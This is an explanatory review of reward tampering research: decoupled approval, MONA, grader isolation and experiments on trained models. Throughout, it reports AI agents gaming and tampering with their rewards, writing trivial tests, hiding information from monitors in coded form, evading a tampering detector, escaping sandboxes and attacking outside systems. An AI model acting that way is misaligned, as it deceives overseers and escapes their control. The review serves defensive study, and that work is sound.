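Decoupled feedback is less effective against a direct incentive to corrupt the data. The predictor may give low scores when the agent starts to corrupt the training data, but a long enough stream of corrupt data could lead many practical predictors to give high ones. The agent may then gain more than it lost at the start. Everitt and Hutter therefore combine decoupled feedback with current-RF optimisation and one of the designs that remove the direct incentive. They leave open how much decoupled data is enough.

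### REALab

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) describe a simulated world they built to test whether agents would tamper with their feedback. Ordinary simulations send rewards through a channel that the agent cannot touch, but in REALab feedback has to pass through physical objects in the same three-dimensional rooms as the agent.

The main device is a pair of blocks, and the difference between their positions along one axis represents a number. At each step, a program that stands in for the human supervisor writes a number by moving one block, the offset block, and the agent reads it from the positions of both. The agent can also push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving the offset block corrupts one reading, because the program puts it back at the next step. Moving the other block, the base block, corrupts every later reading.

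The agent doesn't rewrite any code in REALab. Kumar and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because changing a function's output at every step is equivalent to changing the function if the agent observes the same feedback. So an agent that moves the base block is in much the same position as one that has replaced its predictor.

In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a door that the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small apples first. An agent trained in the standard way, to maximise the reward it reads, ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away.

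### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a simple form of decoupled feedback. The supervisor gives approval, a score for how good an action is when its long-term consequences are taken into account. Since the score already covers the future, the agent can be myopic, meaning that it chooses the action with the highest expected approval and ignores later feedback. At each step,

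1. the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy;
2. it carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other;
3. it receives the supervisor's approval, which the action it carried out may have corrupted;
4. training makes the action it asked about more likely if the approval was high.

In the simplest example, the supervisor gives honest work an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the agent receives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it carries out, it receives 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, suppose the agent tampers with probability p. The average feedback is then 1 + 10p when it asks about work and 10p when it asks about tampering, so work scores higher by 1 whatever the value of p.

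The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. For policy-gradient methods, the average update is then the same as it would be without corruption.

Q-learning needs a further correction. When the current policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so over training, questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated feedback. Uesato and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to updates about actions the agent rarely asks about. In 98 of 100 runs of the simple example, the corrected method favoured honest work more than 80% of the time. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

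The table gives their results on Unlock Door. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
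| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Most of the improvement over standard training came from myopic approval alone. Agents trained with myopic approval didn't seek out the blocks, but they picked them up when gathering apples brought them close. Decoupling removed most or all of the remaining tampering above this accidental rate, even though the supervisor didn't penalise tampering.

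The tampering detector was a neural network that lowered the reward and ended the episode when it judged tampering likely. It detected every case of tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered and the detector did not end the episode. This result fits Everitt and Hutter's argument that penalties fail against an agent that is good enough at tampering.

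Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and the supervisor did penalise tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, and every approval agent, decoupled or not, did so in 3% or fewer. In 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own return every time, while approval without decoupling did so 35% of the time.

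The supervisor in these experiments was almost ideal. It was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and it gave approval for about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge. People may also find it harder to assess actions the agent doesn't take, because they have to imagine the results.

The assumption about corruption is also quite strong. AIgov's fake clicks would violate it, because they raise the approval of one particular option. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the feedback specifically for questions about itself. Suppose the agent tampers with probability p, and tampering adds 10 to the feedback only when the agent asks about tampering. The average feedback about tampering is then 10p, while feedback about work stays at 1, so training favours work only if p is below 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can still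 prevent tampering when such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

### MONA

Google DeepMind later applied myopic approval to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It changes what training maximises at each step:

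ordinary training: present reward + expected later rewards

MONA: present reward + present approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turned out.

In the earlier three-step example, an agent replaces its predictor to get higher rewards later. MONA gives the agent no credit for those later rewards, so it has no reason to start unless the overseer approves of the preparations. The agent can still make long plans, but only from steps the overseer considers useful.

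Farquhar and colleagues confirm this with a causal influence diagram. They show in Theorem 3.1 that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but no later states or rewards. The agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action. Decoupled approval addresses this incentive, provided the action corrupts all feedback equally.

Their first experiment resembles AIgov's situation, because the agent supplies part of the evidence used to judge it. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote test cases for it, then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for correct test cases, even if they covered very little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better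 tests it had not seen. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA had lower measured rewards but wrote better code.

In the second test, the same kind of model reviews loan applications. The applicant's nationality helps to predict the outcome, but a monitor checks the model's notes for mentions of it. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in its notes in coded form, but MONA did not. The third test is a gridworld in which a camera monitors the agent as it moves blocks. The agent is meant to score with only one block. With ordinary training, it learned to obstruct the camera and score twice, but with MONA it did not.

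MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as flattering a user. It also stops an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Because of this drawback, they don't recommend MONA for present systems but propose it for much more capable ones.

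They also found that multi-step reward hacking can return if the approval depends on what happens after the action. An overseer who learns from the results of the agent's work may therefore restore the incentive to manipulate those results, but ignoring them means judging each step by foresight alone.

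## Keeping the predictor out of the agent's reach

MONA and the designs before it try to ensure that an agent gains nothing by corrupting its predictor. Designers can also use ordinary computer security to stop the agent from reaching the predictor. Deliberate corruption requires both access and something to gain, so either approach would prevent it if it worked perfectly.

The security approach was in use before the problem had a name. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that looked for interesting discoveries and could change its own rules of judgement. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts how Lenat would leave it running overnight and find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.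 Lenat responded by separating the code that scored Eurisko's results from the code that Eurisko could modify.

Yampolskiy also considers letting the agent edit its reward function but restoring the original after a short time. He thinks this is a poor substitute, because the agent can make one temporary edit after another. Leike and colleagues thought in 2018 that the known examples of tampering were somewhat contrived, and that whether tampering became a practical problem would depend on how carefully developers followed good software design.

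Developers have to protect the predictor's code, its weights (the numbers a neural network has learned), the channel that carries its output, and the channel people use to update it.

### Code and weights

An agent that runs on the same computer as its predictor, with the same permissions, can edit the predictor's code. The usual remedy is to run the predictor as a separate process, or on a separate machine, and let the agent only submit work to it. This prevents the agent from changing the code. However, the agent still influences the predictor's input, so it can still cause the predictor to give too high a reward.

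Full separation is harder for programming tasks, because a grader usually has to run the agent's code to test it. Most such graders are fixed sets of tests rather than learned predictors, but they serve the same purpose. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) separate running the tests from judging the results. Their system, SplitBench, runs the agent's program in a fresh environment, which is treated as untrusted. A trusted component outside that environment sends in the test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected answers to decide whether the program passes. The answers never enter the test environment, so the agent's code can't forge a pass even if it takes over that environment.

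Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two benchmarks to SplitBench, which agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. When agents with full knowledge of the grading code attacked the converted tasks, SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the others exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

Read-only access is easier to set up, and it stops the agent from changing the predictor but not from studying it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but left other ways to cheat. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the normal versions of the tasks.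 Hiding the predictor completely would also rule out current-RF optimisation, which needs access to it.

Developers can check whether weights have changed by using a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any part of the file does. The check has to run somewhere the agent doesn't control. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a system for training groups of agents, assumes that nothing inside the agents' sandbox (the closed-off environment where they work) can be trusted, including the tools that would run the check, so a server outside the sandbox compares the files with a record made at the start.

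A matching fingerprint shows that the predictor is the one people installed, but not that its scores are right. A predictor that keeps learning needs a new fingerprint after every legitimate update, so the check depends on keeping the agent out of the update process.

### The reward channel

An agent can overwrite the output of a secure predictor if that output passes through the agent's workspace. Developers prevent this by scoring the work elsewhere and sending the reward straight to the training program. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Amazon does this for coding agents. When an agent stops, the training program copies the agent's changes into a separate container, restores the official tests, runs them and passes on the result.

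This prevents the agent's actions from affecting the reward signal, provided nothing else can reach the grading container. In earlier versions of Sandman, the containers accepted commands without checking who sent them. During a live check, an unrelated container ran commands in several of them. Yan and colleagues point out that anyone with such access to a grading container could change the reward. Each container now requires its own secret token.

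Logs can reveal tampering that the other measures failed to prevent. In *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), a program outside the agent's reach records and signs each command as it happens. A second program, with no network connection, then computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the task. If the record has gaps or someone has altered it, the reward is 0. Anyone with the record can recompute the reward.

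The record also shows how an agent reached its result. In one of Ghosh's tasks, three Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this. When Ghosh restated the rule at the relevant step of the instructions, no model opened the file in 24 further episodes.

### The update route

A reward predictor has to keep learning from people, so designers can't just seal the update route. They can instead require every update to carry a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This would stop the agent in Everitt and Hutter's example from installing its own wireless update, as long as the agent couldn't obtain the key.

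A signature identifies who sent an update but doesn't verify the data behind it. If AIgov's fake clicks reach the training data, the manufacturer will sign an update that contains them. Leike and colleagues suggest sending people's instructions through a separate, privileged channel, which should make them easier to protect and harder to imitate than if they arrived among the agent's observations.

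Developers can also test each new version of the predictor before using it. Ghosh requires every grader to give full marks to honest solutions and zero to scripted cheats, and released 40 such cheats with three tasks. Amazon checks that a known correct solution passes and an empty one fails. Two tasks from a widely used benchmark failed this check because the empty solution passed. A predictor that always returned the maximum would fail either test, but a subtler change could pass if the test cases didn't cover it.

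### How much each measure removes

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) collected 419 episodes of reward hacking on 178 agent tasks and identified which episodes each security measure would have made impossible on its own. They distinguish several kinds of exposure, including leaks of hidden information, changes to trusted files, undeclared ways of handing over work, and rewards from an untrusted source.

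| Measure, used alone | Share of exposed tasks it would have fixed |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | 82–95% for each of the four kinds |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of the same gain, but only for leaks |
| Account with few privileges for the agent | About half for leaks and for changes to trusted files |
| Read-only task files | About a third for changes to trusted files |
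| Limits on the system functions the agent can use | 2% |
| No internet access | 2% |

None of the measures helped with graders that awarded credit when something went wrong or whose criterion was too weak. The figure for internet access is low because almost all the exploits in this collection were local.

Isolation can also change the scores of honest work. Yan and colleagues graded 500 correct solutions under several conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, and 11 of those changes occurred when the container had no outgoing connection. Developers therefore have to test a grader under the same restrictions they will use in training.

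### Repairs and failures in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large repair of training environments. By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Under the new process, human reviewers still sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

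Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. These steps protect against theft and outside attack as well as against the company's own models.

Isolation may fail because somebody misconfigured it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were trying to complete the exercises and did not attack their own rewards, so the incidents are evidence about isolation, not about reward predictor corruption. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, and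 in August it conceded it had largely relied on this single layer of defence.

The failure was also hard to notice. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. A fourth, from January, came to light only after the company found a set of transcripts in August that the search had missed. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

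Amazon found a similar fault. Six containers were labelled as having no outgoing connection, but all six could reach the internet because only a modified version of the software installed the block. The service now rejects the label unless it installs the block itself. Anthropic likewise asks its outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

### Whether isolation scales

Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to scale indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. Yampolskiy had earlier taken a similar view, that hiding or hardwiring the reward function would probably work for agents below human intelligence but backfire with much more intelligent ones. Such an agent might break the security or get someone else to do so. If it realised that its designers had deliberately restricted it, it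 might try to influence them. The restriction might also make the agent less capable than an unrestricted rival, which would tempt developers to lift the restriction.

One reply is that breakable protection is enough if it makes tampering less rewarding than leaving the predictor alone. In the earlier worked example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 leaves the predictor alone if replacing it takes five steps instead of three. But deterring the agent takes 51 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, and 511 at 0.999. A more capable agent will also need fewer steps to break any given protection. The reply therefore works for a given agent and a given protection, but developers have to keep strengthening the protection as agents improve, which is close to what Everitt and Hutter were warning about.

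The reply also assumes that the agent weighs the drawbacks of an action against its gains. But over enough attempts, an agent can find a weakness by chance during training. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. If agents stumbled on a fault once per million sandboxes, they would do so about three times in that period, and training could then reinforce what they had done.

The record so far is mixed. SplitBench withstood agents that knew how it worked, and the September assessment attributes the failure to a configuration mistake, not a broken safeguard. However, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation, which is direct evidence for Everitt and Hutter's view.

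### Combining locks with incentives

Even if the agent can't modify the predictor, the predictor may have learned from corrupt data, or the agent may fool it through its sensors. Solving those problems requires the designs that change the agent's incentives.

An agent that isn't trying to tamper with an unlocked predictor can still damage it by accident. Yampolskiy imagines an agent that judges the consequences of changing itself correctly 99% of the time, which he considers superhuman. Even this agent would soon go astray if it made many such decisions. Locking the predictor prevents such damage whatever the agent intends. Leike and colleagues likewise suggest that blocking a dangerous action can be more effective than penalising it heavily.

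Access restrictions also make it easier to choose between the two kinds of current-RF agent. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't protect its predictor, but this matters much less if the predictor runs on a separate machine and accepts only signed updates. A TI-considering agent may resist correction, so the update route needs the strongest protection.

Incentive design, in turn, makes the predictor easier to protect. An agent that gains nothing by changing its predictor has no reason to search for flaws in the safeguards, which then have to protect only against accidents and outsiders.

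## What experiments with trained models have found

In most experiments on reward tampering, a model could alter a scoring script, its own grade, or the input to its reward function. Few came close to letting a model replace a learned predictor while that predictor was scoring it. But the experiments do test the theory's assumptions that a model will tamper when it can and that training gives it a motive to do so.

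### A reward function the model could edit

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. They then gave it the chance to edit a reward function, which they had never trained it to do. The paper presents the model's edits as the first known case of a model generalising from mild gaming to reward tampering.

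McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, rebuilt the tasks with small changes and describe them in detail:

1. A user states their views and asks a question. The model gets a high reward for agreeing with them.
2. A user asks for a rating of some deliberately bad poems, which they want to submit with a university application. The model gets a high reward for a generous rating.
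3. A user asks whether everything on a checklist was done before an expensive training run. Some items assigned to the model were not. The model gets a high reward for reporting that they were. The task comes in two versions, and in the first a note warns that the user will check for lies.
4. A user asks how many training episodes the model has completed. No file contains the answer, but the folder does contain a function that computes a reward and a test that checks whether anyone has changed it.

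The researchers used the last task only for evaluation. The model could run simple commands and plan in a scratchpad that, according to its instructions, nobody would see.

Anthropic's model tampered with the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also hid the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, which puts its true rate at no more than about 0.003% with 95% confidence. Training on the earlier tasks therefore raised the rate roughly 45-fold or more.

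Further training the model not to flatter users substantially lowered the rate of tampering, but not to zero. Adding harmlessness training to the series made no significant difference. Anthropic warned that the setup was artificial, because the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty and told the model it was in training. Anthropic made no claim about how often ordinary models would tamper.

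The experiment also differs considerably from reward predictor corruption. According to the instructions, the model's reward came from a learned preference model and ranged from about −5 to 15. But the file the model could edit contained a one-line function that always returned −10. This function was a mock-up, so changing it did not affect the model's training. A model that made it return another fixed number only replaced one constant with another.

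### Disputed cases

Some readers of the published transcripts objected that the count of 45 included harmless edits. In one trial, the model changed the reward from −10 to −9 to show the user some progress, and told the user what it had done. In another, it deleted the test, set the reward to a million, and claimed to have found a count of a million episodes in the logs. One reader rated two of seven transcripts fully malign, one partly malign, three partly benign and one neither.

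One of the seven cases closely resembles what the theory predicts. The model set the reward to 15, the top of the scale, wrote that every action would now earn 15, and filled the rest of its answer with nonsense words. Still, the reader who rated it thought the model was confused rather than malicious.

The researchers replied that even a well-meant edit was objectionable, because the user had asked only for a number. But they agreed that the scenario was unrealistic and that they should have explained how varied the cases were. The dispute affects the rate more than the main finding. If only a quarter of the 45 cases were real tampering, there would still be about 11, compared with none in the much larger baseline.

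Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026) were similarly cautious in their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three raters independently scored 19 studies on whether each measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold elsewhere. They settled differences by majority vote. The review rated the 2024 experiment "proceed with caution" on all three questions, which made its evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible" overall.

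That label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models will hack their rewards. Uuk and colleagues accepted that a model can learn to tamper, but doubted whether models would do so without an artificial series of tasks to prepare them. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so they did not rate the later experiments that address this doubt.

### Learning from reflection

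Models can discover some kinds of cheating without any change to their weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues showed a model its reward after each attempt, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again with its earlier attempts in its context. They used four models that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

On the second version of the checklist task, GPT-4o mini cheated in 2% of these sequences, although it had never done so in 10,000 single attempts. More capable models cheated more often, in up to 97% of sequences.

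Reflection alone never led a model to edit the reward function. GPT-4o mini had 512 sequences of up to ten attempts each, or at most 5,120 attempts. At the Anthropic experiment's rate of 0.14%, about seven of 5,120 attempts would have involved tampering. The two experiments used different models, but the comparison suggests that training on the earlier tasks contributed to tampering in a way that reflection did not.

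McKee-Reid and colleagues then used reflection to produce training data. For each task, they collected the attempts that earned a high reward, trained GPT-4o mini on them, and moved on to the next task. In two of three runs, the trained model occasionally edited the reward function when first given the final task. In one transcript, it reasoned that a positive value would trick its overseers into giving it more reward.

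None of the three runs without reflection led to reward tampering, but two of them stopped early because they produced fewer than ten successful examples of the next task to train on. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the one complete run, which had only 19 training examples for one of its tasks. The experiment also used the same kind of mock reward file as the original one, and treated any edit that made the function return a positive number as tampering.

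### A model that grades itself

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model can set its reward without editing anything. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

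- In the control condition, an external score of the answer was the reward.
- In the honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the external score was still the reward.
- In the self-grade condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from whether the grade counted.

On summarisation, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Accuracy was measured by ROUGE, which is based on how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Even good summaries can score low on ROUGE, so it is better to compare the 0.05 with the control model's 0.20 than with a perfect 1.

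On summarisation, the models inflated their own grades even when the grades had no effect on reward. In this honest condition, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55. The gap was about 0.92 in the self-grade condition, where grades did affect reward, so about 60% of it was present without the incentive. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the models barely inflated their grades in the honest condition.

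Inflating grades did not always stop a model from learning the task. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still overstating its own grades. This is consistent with the proof that self-grading favours manipulation, because a model can answer correctly and also give itself a perfect grade.

The outcome of this experiment is closer to the theory than that of the editable script experiment. The grader was a learned system, and by the end of training it returned almost the maximum for poor summaries. But the training algorithm caused this by reinforcing high grades, which the model could produce from the start. The model did not need to understand where its reward came from or plan to change it.

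### Tampering with what the reward function reads

Two studies from 2026 let agents change the information that determines their reward while leaving the reward function alone.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. In one environment, an agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while the hidden reward counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. Çağatan and Zhao ran four language models for 100 episodes each without training them on the task.

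| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the four models got more observed than hidden reward, which is consistent with using the bucket. They were far from exploiting it fully, since the observed reward could have reached about 55. The prompts also left out the agent's goal and how it would earn reward, so a model could have used the bucket without intending to deceive. Such scores can be misleading. In another environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking looked safe because it let itself be switched off, but it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

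Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. These did not include the tomato task, so the results cover gaming but not tampering. In a boat race, the agent earned reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models learned to step back and forth over one tile, which gave them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have earned nearly 50 on both measures, but the models found the exploit at once and never tried it. In another environment, prompts urging a model to explore made it explore more at first, but it still settled on an unsafe shortcut.

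This suggests that training quickly reinforces an exploit that a model can find by chance in a step or two. It gives less reason to expect a model to discover an exploit that takes many unrewarded steps, such as breaking into a protected predictor, unless the model already knows or can work out what those steps would achieve.

### When tampering is a mistake

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a reward that should have made tampering unattractive. An agent in a gridworld must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for the goal, it gets one for relieving three needs, for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The extra reward at each step is

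D(needs before the step) − D(needs after the step)

where D is the sum of the squares of the three needs. Over a whole episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the starting value minus the final one. The agent can therefore never earn more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from its needs, whatever it does.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent that only pressed reset would get at most 0.75. In the settings used to train agents with the reset, an agent that pressed it once or twice and then reached the goal could get at least 1.46 on every layout checked, so the best policy still does the task.

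With the reset action available, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents hadn't learned to favour the reset action. Their choices stayed close to random overall, and at one growth rate they pressed reset less often than an agent acting at random would. This is probably because an agent with no needs left to relieve gets no extra reward for picking up the key or opening the door, so it loses the signal that had guided it towards the goal.

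All 20 runs learned the task when each press incurred a small penalty of 0.1, but only 3 of 20 did when the penalty was 0.01. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at 0.1. The result doesn't contradict Everitt and Hutter's argument against penalties, which concerns agents that can replace the function that imposes the penalty, because the reset action could not change the penalty here.

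Resetting alters the reward function's input, so it is not predictor corruption. But it shows a limit of analysing incentives alone, because a design that gives an ideal agent little reason to tamper may still fail with one that learns by trial and error. In a simplified version of the task, resetting was worth only about 0.01 to a perfect planner at the slower growth rate, yet having the option was enough to ruin training.

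### Whether trained models seek reward

Reinforcing a model for high grades or easy exploits does not show that it pursues reward for its own sake, as Turner stressed in his objection to the theory. To test whether it does, researchers have to distinguish pursuing reward from trying to do the task.

Models seem to cheat more often when they can see how they are scored. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in about 30% of runs on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR cautioned that the second set was also harder and used different supporting software. Seeing the scoring function makes it easier to exploit, but a model that exploits it may still care only about finishing the task.

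In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a more direct test at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

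They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swap the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking for style X is then

(rate of X when the grader rewards X and users prefer Y) − (rate of X when the grader rewards Y and users prefer X)

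A positive result means the model favours the grader. The swap is necessary because a model that tries to please users might otherwise adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues use training instead of stating the preferences in a prompt, because models often recognise such a prompt as a test. They checked the method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and in their main check it identified the right target each time.

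Researchers tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest, but it can complete its work only by breaking that promise. The documents put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
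|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewards completion, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It became mostly honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, even though they also described leaders who preferred completion. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3's preference for the grader over users and developers also tended to rise during training, while its preferences among the others changed little.

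In another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacks strengthened the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original version and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

Højmark and colleagues also review signs of reward-seeking in Anthropic's models. A monitor that reads internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than a mention of graders, because it indicates that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

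None of this quite meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, a model that would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward. The late version of o3 got the grader's approval by completing the task, and it had no way to alter the grader. The test also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other goal. The test does show that beliefs about what earns reward can strongly influence a trained model, and that this influence can grow as training continues.

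### A model trained on flawed environments

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic described Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus that they had trained on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They thought this plausibly resembled a real training run in which developers made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

The model learned to cheat while training on hackable environments, then went much further in simulated evaluations. It broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also tried to take over a grader and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In its reasoning, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack, so the training is the most likely cause.

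When an evaluation had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current episode. They concluded that it was probably seeking reward within each episode.

This result makes it hard to argue that training cannot produce a reward seeker. It also partly answers the objection to the 2024 experiment, because Hacker-Opus learned from environments built for real training instead of tasks invented to teach dishonesty. But the researchers chose those environments because they were flawed. The result doesn't show how often reward-seeking arises when developers remove most of the flaws, so it does not settle Turner's prediction about ordinary training.

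It even fits his account of how reward works, because the thinking that precedes reward in a hackable environment often includes thinking about the grader. The model had many chances to pick up the habit of thinking about the grader across the 80 environments.

Hacker-Opus appears not to look as far ahead as Everitt and Hutter's agent, and an agent that counts only reward from the current episode has less to gain from replacing its predictor. In the earlier three-step example, tampering would give such an agent more total reward only if the episode lasted at least eight steps, assuming all rewards in the episode count equally. The agent also has no reason to defend the new predictor after the episode ends.

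Cohen expects a far-sighted reward maximiser to behave well until it can secure its reward permanently. An agent that cares only about the current episode should be easier to catch in one respect, because it gains nothing by waiting for a later one. Even so, the Anthropic researchers found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment evaluations that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. Developers could easily miss such a model unless they test it with a grader it could cheat.
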